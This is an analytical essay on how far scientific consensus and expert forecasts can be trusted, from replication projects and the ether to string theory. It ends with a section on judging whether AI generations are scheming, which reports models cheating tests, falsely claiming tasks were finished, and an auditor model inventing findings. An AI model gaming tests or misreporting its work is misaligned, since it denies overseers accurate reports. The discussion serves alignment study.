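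Frequent citation also doesn't show that experts accept a finding, since critics cite papers too. The Register (2005) reported that none of the challenged treatments had become a standard recommendation. It also quoted Ioannidis's warning that there was no proof the later studies were right. Tatsioni (2007) found that some specialists continued to defend vitamin E in papers as protection against heart disease after large trials had contradicted the claim.

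### How long conclusions about liver disease lasted

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues measured how long medical conclusions last. They took the main conclusion from each of 474 articles about cirrhosis or hepatitis, published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, six liver specialists, who did not know who had written each article or when, judged 285 of the conclusions still true and the rest obsolete or false.

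*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) reports the verdicts as updated in 2009, when the panel considered 60% of the conclusions true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The half-life of a conclusion was 45 years, but this figure counts obsolete conclusions as failures. A correct finding that one drug is better than another becomes obsolete when doctors stop using both.

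The half-life is also unreliable for prediction. Clough's *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* reports from the 2002 study that only 26% of conclusions survived for 50 years, but only about two dozen articles in the sample were old enough in 2000 to test this. If conclusions failed at a steady rate with a half-life of 45 years, about 37 of the 285 true ones should have failed between 2000 and 2009, but the panel downgraded three. Its members were revising earlier verdicts instead of starting afresh, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

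### Practices that doctors already used

An established medical practice is more like an accepted theory than a single finding is, because doctors act on it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) reports 396 medical reversals among 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017. A medical reversal is a trial in which an established practice did no better than an older or less intensive one.

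For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more side effects. But the team also counted a practice as established if they could show that people used it outside trials, even if it was not widespread. Their list therefore includes wearable fitness trackers as an aid to weight loss, which were popular but far from a medical consensus.

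The 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new practices. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate is 24%. Systematic reviews, which pool evidence from many studies, confirmed only 209 of the reversals, and counting just those lowers the rate to 13%. These figures count trials rather than practices, and two of the reversals concern the same technique for heart bypass surgery without stopping the heart. The rate was lower in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

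None of these is the failure rate for all medical practices, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. A trial takes money and willing patients, and usually starts from some doubt about whether the practice works. No ethics committee would approve a trial that left half the patients with severe bleeding untreated. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. If doubts lead researchers to test 50 of the useless ones and 150 of the 900 that work, a quarter of the tested practices will fail, although only a tenth of all practices are useless. Journal editors may add to the distortion by preferring surprising results.

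In the same example, 50 useless practices remain in use because nobody has tested them. An error can go untested because experts are very confident, as when physicists assumed that parity held in weak interactions. The 24% figure is probably too high for established practices as a whole, but we cannot tell from the trials by how much.

### Repeating studies in the social sciences

Replication projects partly avoid this problem by using a rule to choose which studies to repeat. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Almost all the originals had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, but only 36% of the repeats did.

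The largest recent project is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers and also tested whether people and machines can forecast replication results, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the replication results. The researchers picked papers at random from those published in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018, and tested positive claims from them on data the original authors had not used. They completed tests of 274 claims from 164 papers.

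Counted by paper, 49% of the results replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and showed the same pattern. About 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect that went against the original. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. The selection was not completely random, because the researchers could repeat only studies for which they had the skills and resources. Of the 1,500 papers they considered eligible, they started work on 198.

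The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. The researchers tried 13 measures, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. The lowest is the share of papers whose original effect fell within the margin of error of the new one. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, which favours success because the old data were already positive.

The title of Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) overstates the finding, because one failed attempt does not show that a result cannot be replicated or that it is false. The new studies were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time, but true effects are often smaller than the first published estimates. Suppose that 2.5% of false findings replicate by chance. SCORE's 49% replication rate then implies that about 53% of the original findings were real if real effects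 replicate 90% of the time, or about 69% if they replicate 70% of the time.

### Claims that nearly every specialist accepts

Vickers studies a much more select group of claims that meet his 95% standard for consensus in a large and diverse community. He argues that scientists have never overturned such a claim. In Bacevic and Vickers's *When is a Fact a Fact?*, he says that 100% agreement never happens in science and that he would call 80% a weak consensus.

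Vickers's best evidence comes from cases where new instruments let scientists check a consensus directly. Geologists agreed that continents move before satellites could measure the movement, and chemists agreed that benzene molecules are hexagonal before microscopes could show them. He says the consensus proved right in every such case.

*Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* (Alai) reports Peter Vickers's claim that at least about 6% of specialists still disputed each widely accepted claim that later failed. The 6% figure can hardly be a measurement, since nobody surveyed the specialists at the time. The earlier belief that continents do not move looks like a counterexample, and Inside Science describes Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, as fighting an established consensus. But Vickers concluded from the history that the believers in fixed continents had neither 95%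 agreement nor a diverse enough community, according to Branch's (2024) review, *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*.

Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case, because agreement on some of its principles may well have passed 95%. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, excludes it because the physicists were nearly all wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He suggests that a more diverse community would have been more cautious, and cites research on overconfidence in men, including a study of people who trade shares. He adds that he can set a high standard because he claims only that whatever meets his criteria will last, not that everything else will fail.

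Branch objects that Vickers never defines diversity of perspectives or shows that a community of men must lack it. He also points out that the higher Vickers sets the standard, the less interesting his claim becomes. The philosopher Miriam Solomon's proposed standard for proper consensus has a similar problem. According to *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, arguably no theory has ever met it, not even plate tectonics, her model case.

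The main worry is that Vickers may have fitted his criteria to outcomes he already knew. If every failed consensus turns out on inspection to have lacked diversity, no failure can count against his view. The philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín makes a related objection, that the reasoning is circular because people would have to judge whether a community was diverse enough by whether its claims lasted. Vickers replies that satellites confirm continental drift regardless of how diverse the geologists were, so such cases can help show how much diversity is enough. This answers the circularity objection, but the criteria still need testing on claims that weren't used to set them. One way would be to survey scientists about many claims now and check the results in 50 years, which his institute could make possible.

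Like Fahrbach's nine stable theories, Vickers's record is also weak evidence because it is short. He gives 30 examples of established facts, such as that smoking causes cancer. Even if someone had picked them at random decades ago from claims that met his criteria, their survival would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 claims, all surviving.

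Alai thinks the record is not enough in any case, because scientists might reach 95% agreement by following one another. He looks to risky predictions for a reason to expect that theories with such strong agreement are true. Astronomers predicted Neptune's position to within one degree either way, which he says a false theory would have had only a one in 180 chance of doing. He concludes that the part of Newton's theory they relied on had a 179 in 180 chance of being true. This is the same mistake as in the disease test, because it ignores how many false theories astronomers might have tried. Alai replies that scientists don't pick theories at random, but then his argument depends on how good they are at picking them.

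Vickers's facts are also narrower than most theories, which makes them less likely to be wrong. He counts it as established that South America split from Africa about 140 million years ago, but says that specialists may seriously disagree about why.

### From findings to theories

The table lists failure rates for single findings first, then for practices that researchers chose to test, then for claims with nearly unanimous support.

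| Source | What was counted | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 45 highly cited claims that a treatment works | Later research found no benefit | 16%, plus 16% with weaker effects |
| Poynard and colleagues | 474 conclusions about liver disease | Specialists judged it false | 21%, plus 19% obsolete |
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | No significant effect when repeated | 64% |
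| *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* | 164 social science papers | No significant effect with the same pattern | 51% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 trials of established practices | No better than older or lesser care | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 trials of established cancer practices | No better than older or lesser care | 13% |
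| Vickers | Claims that 95% of a diverse community call facts | Scientists later rejected the claim | No known cases, but no count of the total |

Only the last row requires a consensus, and it is the only row without a measured rate. The rates in the other rows cannot simply be applied to theories, because findings and theories fail in different ways. Findings often outlast the theories that explain them. Light still travels through moving water as Fizeau reported, and the bright spot still appears behind a disc. A replication project in 1880 would have confirmed most findings in optics without showing that the ether does not exist.

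When a theory does rest on doubtful findings, how likely it is to be wrong depends on how many of them it needs, as well as on how often such findings are wrong. Suppose a theory has three independent findings behind it, each with a 50% chance of being real. The chance that it has the support it needs is one in eight if it needs all three, but seven in eight if any one is enough.

The rates are most useful for a theory that rests on one or two studies nobody has repeated. For a recent claim in psychology or economics, SCORE's figure of about half is a reasonable starting point. It would be much too pessimistic for germ theory, which many independent kinds of evidence support. None of the rates is much help in judging theories that nobody can test yet, because the researchers needed later evidence to identify the errors.

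## How well do experts judge a theory before it can be tested?

String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, in an attempt to explain gravity and the other forces of nature together. Physicists have worked on it for decades without being able to test it, and many trust it anyway. The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to work out when such trust is reasonable. In a letter to the magazine Inference, he points out that the most far-reaching ideas in physics now tend to go untested for more than a scientific generation.

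Dawid's case depends partly on how often such trust has proved justified, which nobody has measured for theories. In studies of other predictions, experts did fairly well at judging whether published findings would replicate, but no better than chance at judging which of two new methods would work better.

### Three arguments for an untested theory

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments that can make an untested theory more probable:

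- No alternatives: scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- Unexpected explanation: scientists developed the theory to solve one problem, then found that it also explains others.
- Track record, which Dawid calls the meta-inductive argument: similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed once scientists could test them.

He leaves out elegance and gut feeling. Nobody has a clear way to measure either, and people who argue from elegance usually assume that elegant theories do better. If they checked this by counting how often elegant theories succeeded and failed, they would be using a track record.

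All three arguments support a theory by suggesting that few other theories could fit the evidence. If a problem has only one solution, scientists will not find a second, and the one they have found will probably pass its tests. That theory will probably explain other things too, because when there are fewer possible theories than problems, each theory has to solve more than one problem on average. Stanford argues against this view because he thinks scientists keep missing rival theories.

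Dawid calls this support "non-empirical confirmation", which sounds stronger than he intends. Philosophers usually say that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, whereas physicists often mean that the evidence settles the matter. Dawid says non-empirical arguments have never been conclusive in any field of science, but he thinks they can be strong, as when physicists confidently expected the Higgs boson before experimenters found the particle in 2012.

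He also argues only that a theory is viable, not that it is true. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy. By this standard, a physicist in 1905 could have been right to trust Lorentz's version of the ether theory, because it made the same predictions as Einstein's theory and so was viable wherever Einstein's was. An argument for viability therefore can't settle whether the ether exists.

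### The argument as a calculation

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find a rival can make a theory more probable. They use four quantities:

- T: the theory agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of rival theories that meet the same requirements and fit the same data.
- D: the difficulty of finding a rival, which also depends on the scientists' ability and resources.
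- F: scientists have not found a rival.

They make five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many rivals exist, the failure to find one says nothing more about T.
2. D and Y are independent.
3. Greater difficulty never makes F less likely, and more rivals never make it more likely.
4. More rivals never make T more likely.
5. The scientist gives some probability to at least two values of Y, and the lower one makes both F and T more likely.

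It follows that P(T | F) > P(T). The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, unless they are certain that there are.

The increase may be tiny, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has either no rivals or many, and that its chance of being right is 90% if it has none and 10% if it has many. If it has many, scientists have a 10% chance of missing them all when the problem is easy and an 80% chance when it is hard. Easy and hard problems are equally likely, so the overall chance of missing all the rivals, if there are many, is 45%.

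| Initial chance that there are no rivals | Chance the theory is right, before the search | Chance the theory is right, after scientists find no rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 26% | 39% |
| 60% | 58% | 72% |

Someone who is almost certain at the start that unknown rivals exist, as Stanford might be, barely changes their mind when a search finds none. In the 20% case, the failed search also raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50% to 75%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Failing to find a rival may be better evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is right.

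A track record can help to separate the two explanations. If untested theories in a field usually turn out to be viable, that suggests they had few rivals, since a lack of ability among the scientists would not explain their success. Such a record could justify starting from 60% in the table instead of 20%. The no-alternatives argument also helps to identify the relevant past theories, which are those that had no known rivals either.

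Dawid thinks that none of the three arguments is significant alone and that string theory needs all of them. String theory is so much harder than earlier theories that physicists may be worse at judging what alternatives it has. But he argues that its unexpected explanations suggest physicists understand the subject well enough for the record of earlier theories to apply.

### Which past theories count?

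A track record is a base rate, so it depends on the reference class, meaning the set of theories counted. The natural precedents for string theory are general relativity and the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and the forces between them, except gravity. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) calls this choice awkward. Both theories are also well known because they succeeded, so someone who cites only these two is selecting on the outcome, as Laudan did when he listed theories that failed.

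A fair count would include every theory that had no known rival at some date despite a serious search, whatever happened to it later. The ether in 1880 seems to qualify, since it had no worked-out rival and its link to electricity was the kind of unexpected explanation that Dawid values. Le Verrier also had a track record when he proposed Vulcan, because the same reasoning had led him to Neptune.

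It is unclear how the ether would affect the count. Versions that implied a detectable ether wind failed, but Lorentz's later version was viable. Anyone compiling the record would have to decide which version to include and whether being viable is enough, and could easily choose whatever suits their conclusion.

*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) gives a more demanding version of the track-record argument, in which the criteria that favour the new theory must already have succeeded at selecting theories that later passed their tests. A list of successes cannot show this, because it leaves out how often theories with known rivals did just as well.

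### Critics and replies

Some critics think the track record adds nothing. *Doubts for Dawid's non-empirical theory assessment* (2018) argues that when a new theory grows out of an older one, scientists already take the older theory's successful predictions into account in normal testing. Because Dawid's three arguments depend on one another, the failure of one casts doubt on the others.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), objects that people are blinded by their beliefs and accumulate arguments for them. He considers such arguments valuable but too weak to make a theory reliable. He also says that string theory has alternatives, although string theorists often call it "the only game in town". If he is right, the no-alternatives argument for string theory fails at its first step. The dispute is partly over what counts as an alternative. Dawid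 and colleagues leave that to the scientific community, but here the community disagrees, and the people best placed to judge have often spent their careers on one of the candidates.

Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can't persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. The proof also assumes that a problem's difficulty is independent of its number of solutions. This looks doubtful, since a problem may be hard because it has few solutions, but *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the result without that assumption.

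Tushar Menon argues that finding no alternatives makes a significant difference only to someone who starts with implausible beliefs about how many there are. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that these beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. In terms of the table, Menon thinks nobody has good reason to start at 60%, while Dawid thinks a field's success can provide one. Dawid's reply therefore raises again the question of how to measure that success.

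Critics also worry that a no-alternatives argument could discourage people from looking for alternatives. *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid 2020) argues that it gives them a reason to look, and the calculation supports this. A failed search would raise the theory's chance of being right from 26% to 39% if scientists would miss existing rivals 45% of the time, but to 67% if they would miss them only 10% of the time. Supporters of string theory who want to use the argument therefore have reason to want others to search hard for rivals. If nearly all the jobs go to string theorists, a failure to find alternatives is only weak evidence for the theory.

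Dawid agrees that we should learn from experience how reliable these arguments are. Doing so properly would require judgements that people recorded before they knew the outcome. Researchers have collected such judgements for findings and methods.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Several teams have asked researchers to predict which published studies would replicate. Sometimes they used prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out only if a particular study replicates. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance that the study will replicate.

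In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported results from prediction markets on whether 41 of the studies that the Open Science Collaboration was repeating would replicate. Counting any price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. A survey of the same traders before the markets opened predicted 58% correctly. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled this project with three later ones in economics, psychology and other social sciences. Across the 103 findings, about half of which had replicated, the markets were right 73% of the time. Average survey forecasts did almost as well, so trading added little accuracy.

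Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the markets' accuracy, based on 103 findings, is roughly 64% to 80%. Researchers clearly know something about which results in their fields to trust. Some of what they know is easy to get from the original papers, because findings with stronger statistical evidence replicated more often. The traders also tended to be too optimistic. In the economics project, the average price implied that about 75% of the 18 studies would replicate, but only 11 (61%) did.

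The traders were judging findings that someone had already tested once. They could look at the sample size and the strength of the evidence, which an untested theory doesn't have. They also knew that an answer would come within months or a few years, and they could earn money by being right.

### Do independent committees agree?

Experts who judge a paper for a conference usually don't learn whether they were right, but comparing independent committees shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently review 166 submitted papers in 2014 and 882 in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers both times. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites an agreement rate of 75.8% for 2021.

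This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree on a quarter of all papers, each rejects half of the papers that the other accepts.

Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later counted the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations over the following seven years for accepted papers, but some correlation for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers but bad at identifying the best ones. Citations measure influence, not correctness, but reviewers are partly trying to predict influence.

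Most of these papers proposed methods or reported experiments, and the reviewers could see the results. Researchers who want to know how well experts judge an idea without results have to ask for their judgment before anyone tries it.

### Rating research ideas before and after the work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas that experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had written the other 24. All were about prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written the idea, rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

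| Rating | Average before | Average after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |

Experts rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ones before the ideas were tested and slightly lower afterwards, although the difference was no longer statistically significant. Reviewers had been about right on average about how effective the human ideas would be, but the correlation of 0.02 suggests they could barely tell which ones would work.

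This evidence is weaker than the correlations make it look. With about 20 ideas in each group, a correlation would have to be above about 0.4 to stand out from chance. Random differences between reviewers can also hide real skill. If they account for half the variation in both sets of ratings, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.25. The first set of ratings was also not purely a forecast, since one reviewer called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and judged the idea on the assumption that the experiments would succeed.

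Once results were available, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poor choices of measurement that they had mostly overlooked in the proposals. Some of these problems were visible from the start. For example, one AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen and colleagues avoided vague ratings by asking experts which of two ideas would do better on a set of standard tests. They took the pairs from conference papers that had already compared them, removed the results from the descriptions, and recruited 25 specialists in language technology. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair.

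The majority choice was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. Using only the best specialist on each of the five topics raised this to 60%, but that figure overstates their accuracy because the researchers chose those specialists by their answers to the same questions. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the majority runs from about 35% to 63%. So the experts may have some skill, but probably less than the replication markets showed.

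The specialists agreed with the majority on their own panel 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. But 75.1% is only slightly above the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins, which is more than 50% because each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

They failed even though the answers were predictable to some extent. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs whose winners were known and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It picked the winner in 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The best general-purpose models available at the time did no better than guessing, even with the same tool. The trained model had received feedback on thousands of comparisons, far more than most researchers get.

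Wen and colleagues also report that experts were often misled by pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one. The researchers selected these pairs because the complex idea was worse, so anyone with even a slight preference for complexity would do badly on them. The result therefore can't show whether complexity is a warning sign.

The source of the pairs creates another selection problem. Ideas that failed completely rarely become conference papers, so the experts mostly compared methods good enough to publish. They might do better at separating promising ideas from hopeless ones, which would fit what Cortes and Lawrence found.

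### Trying every idea

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) dealt with this problem by testing every idea, including those ranked last. The judges were AI models, not people. Each model read a recent paper on language technology, proposed five small experiments, estimated the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Another AI system tried to carry out all 415 experiments.

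The forecasts were more accurate than using the overall success rate as the prediction. But they were not measurably more accurate than those from a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals, so the extra reading had not clearly helped. The models' top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than whichever experiment the model had written down first. AI models also judged which experiments were valuable, so we can't tell from the study how human experts would compare.

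*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on a different skill, learning from experimental results. Participants designed one experiment at a time and saw its result before designing the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. Someone who guesses badly at first can still do well on this task by dropping failed ideas quickly, which isn't possible with a theory that nobody can test.

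### What Anthropic's 2026 study measured

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared humans' and AI agents' ideas for training AI models to avoid specific faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. The 28 human participants had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. The team then trained small models with each idea and measured how much the faults decreased.

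For each of the seven faults, the best method from the AI agents beat the best human idea. But the agents could see their scores and try again, while people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' best method also came from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The study measured how well the ideas worked but reports no forecasts of how well people expected them to work, so it gives only a hint about foresight. Participants chose the fault they felt most confident about reducing, and a second expert checked each idea for technical soundness. Even so, for three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. This standard was hard to meet, because a method had to improve every one of several tests to score above zero. Participants may also have felt more confident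 about one fault than the others without expecting to succeed.

The team could not check the second expert's judgement either, because it trained models only with accepted ideas. The AI agents likewise compared several candidates each time but tested only the one they chose. Chen and colleagues could have measured foresight fairly easily by asking participants to predict their own scores, or by asking other experts to rank the ideas before training began.

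### How long the answer takes

| What people or models judged | Kind of thing | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|
| The Higgs mechanism | Theory | In 2012, 48 years after physicists proposed it |
| String theory | Theory | Not yet |
| Studies in the replication projects | Findings | Within months or a few years |
| Papers at NeurIPS | Mostly methods and findings | No direct answer, but citations after seven years |
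| Ideas in the study by Si and colleagues | Methods | Within about three months |
| Pairs in the study by Wen and colleagues | Methods | Already known, but not to the judges |
| Experiments in the study by Kanke | Predictions about small experiments | After at most 45 minutes of computing |
| Human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues | Methods | After about 30 minutes of training, but with no forecasts to check |

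Nobody has measured how accurately experts judge theories like the two in the table, partly because such theories take so long to test. It takes about 190 yes-or-no forecasts to reliably tell someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Researchers who forecast whether studies will replicate could make that many in a few years, but a physicist might live to see the answer for only one or two major theories. Theorists could make more forecasts by predicting smaller results that their theories depend on, such as whether a calculation will be consistent. That would show how well they understand a theory's details, but they could predict most of these results correctly and still be wrong about the theory.

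## What do past scientific errors show about alignment researchers' judgement of theory?

When Bowkis and colleagues cite the ether, they are warning about a plan for aligning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under the plan, each generation of AI agents would help human researchers study the next one, and the agents would gradually take over the research. At every stage, researchers would estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and deploy it only if the probability was low enough. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the research. Their argument has five premises:

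1. Difficulty: the estimate depends on judgements that have no clear test of correctness, such as what an experiment on a weak AI shows about a stronger one.
2. Fallibility: people are systematically bad at many judgements of this kind.
3. Correction: science has progressed anyway, because later tests exposed many of the mistakes.
4. Danger: alignment researchers cannot rely on later tests, because people might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.
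5. Automation: mistakes in AI-written research will be harder to catch than mistakes in human research.

They conclude that a large body of research could look convincing and still be wrong about whether an AI is safe.

The history of science supports only the points that researchers make mistakes and that mistakes can be corrected. Alignment theories are hard to judge because of what researchers are trying to measure. They cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. They also have to combine many studies, which may share an assumption. Suppose ten studies suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being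 false, and would all be misleading if it were, that chance is at least 10%.

The premise about automation rests on how developers train AI models. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones people miss. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts.

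Direct evidence also comes from AI systems that do safety research. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to look for hidden faults in other models. They first scored each investigation separately and used the score as the reward, but the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same faulty model. Rosu and Wang knew what a correct report should contain because they had planted the faults, but researchers checking a new superintelligence would not know this.

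### What the ether adds

Bowkis and colleagues call human judgement in the history of science "consistently unreliable". They say that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or put huge effort into unproductive ones, giving the ether as their example. Like other arguments from a famous error, this one needs four steps: judgement, typicality, frequency and transfer.

The ether's failure is weak evidence that physicists had poor judgement, because in 1880 they had good indirect evidence for the ether and no worked-out rival theory. Maxwell was too sure of the ether, but the idea was productive and helped Fresnel reach equations that physicists still use.

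If physicists had weighed their evidence badly, alignment research would need better judges, but if they weighed it well and were too sure of the result, alignment researchers should leave more room for explanations that nobody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues want safety estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims given a 90% probability should be true. A physicist who gave the ether an 80% chance in 1880 could have been perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though the theory was false.

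Parity conservation would have been a better example of poor judgement, because physicists wrongly assumed, without testing, that it held for the weak interaction. Alignment researchers risk the same mistake if they test a method on weak models and assume it will work on much stronger ones. However, physicists could safely correct their error with an experiment.

The ether also illustrates another premise, that evidence is difficult to combine. Maxwell's evidence from optics and electricity seemed independent, but both kinds relied on his assumption that every process takes place in a medium. When physicists gave up that assumption, they lost both arguments for the ether at once, although the measurements were sound.

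The evidence that the ether case is typical is also weak, because Bowkis and colleagues chose it as an example of error. They do mention successes, including quantum mechanics and general relativity, but credit them to iteration, the process of proposing, testing and revising ideas. But iteration itself depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which ideas deserve a test and what a surprising result means. After 1887, for example, physicists had to judge whether the failure to detect an ether wind refuted the theory or was a puzzle to solve within it. If people were consistently unreliable at this, iteration would not have worked as well as it did. The history of physics therefore supports a milder claim, that people judge well enough to make progress when tests regularly expose their mistakes.

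"Consistently" is also a claim about frequency, which one case cannot support. Modern studies are more useful, though their results are mixed. Researchers did better than chance at predicting which published findings would replicate, but specialists did no better than chance at picking the better of two AI methods. The second finding would support the fallibility premise more directly than the ether does, because it concerns people judging AI research without seeing the results.

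What remains of the historical premise is that competent people with good evidence can accept a false theory and be too sure of it. This is enough for the wider argument, because the plan requires a series of correct estimates. Suppose that each estimate has a 95% chance of being right about whether the next generation is safe, independently of the others. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one is wrong is

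1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A judge who is right 95% of the time is reliable by ordinary standards. Bowkis and colleagues' arguments about danger, correlated evidence and AI-written research would be just as strong without the ether example.

### Research that experiment or proof can check

Whether the record of physics applies to alignment depends on which alignment research someone has in mind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the categories are:

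- "Number go up": people can check whether a clear measurement has improved, such as how often a model cheats.
- Normal science: people have to interpret results, but they can use experiments or mathematical proof to test the interpretation.
- Conceptual research: neither experiment nor proof helps much by the time people need an answer, so they have to think and argue about it.

Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. One example is training a model on flawed code and seeing how its other behaviour changes. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include definitions of agency, early proposals for supervising AI systems cleverer than their supervisors, and overall strategies for safety. He thinks people have been fairly good at evaluating normal science but weak at evaluating work in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism.

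On this division, research on the ether was mostly normal science, because Fizeau could test Fresnel's formula with moving water and Michelson could look for an ether wind. Einstein's theory was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Long-running disputes in philosophy are therefore a better precedent for an untestable alignment theory than nineteenth-century physics.

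Carlsmith's evidence that conceptual fields have a weak record is that their experts still disagree. In one respect this is better evidence than a list of famous errors, because we can use it without knowing which theory is right. If experts divide evenly among three theories that contradict one another, at least two thirds of them are wrong. But this disagreement shows that many individual experts are wrong, not that a consensus is wrong, because a field whose experts have never agreed on a theory has no examples of an accepted theory that failed.

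Carlsmith expects researchers to need conceptual work to reach a safe superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that they can first build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. But he says that deciding whether such a system is safe would still be partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk. Bowkis and colleagues largely agree with him on this point.

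A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on concepts too. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two very different figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments might confirm both numbers. The reader's explanation was that one experiment had instead measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between the cells. More data would not help someone who had not thought of this distinction.

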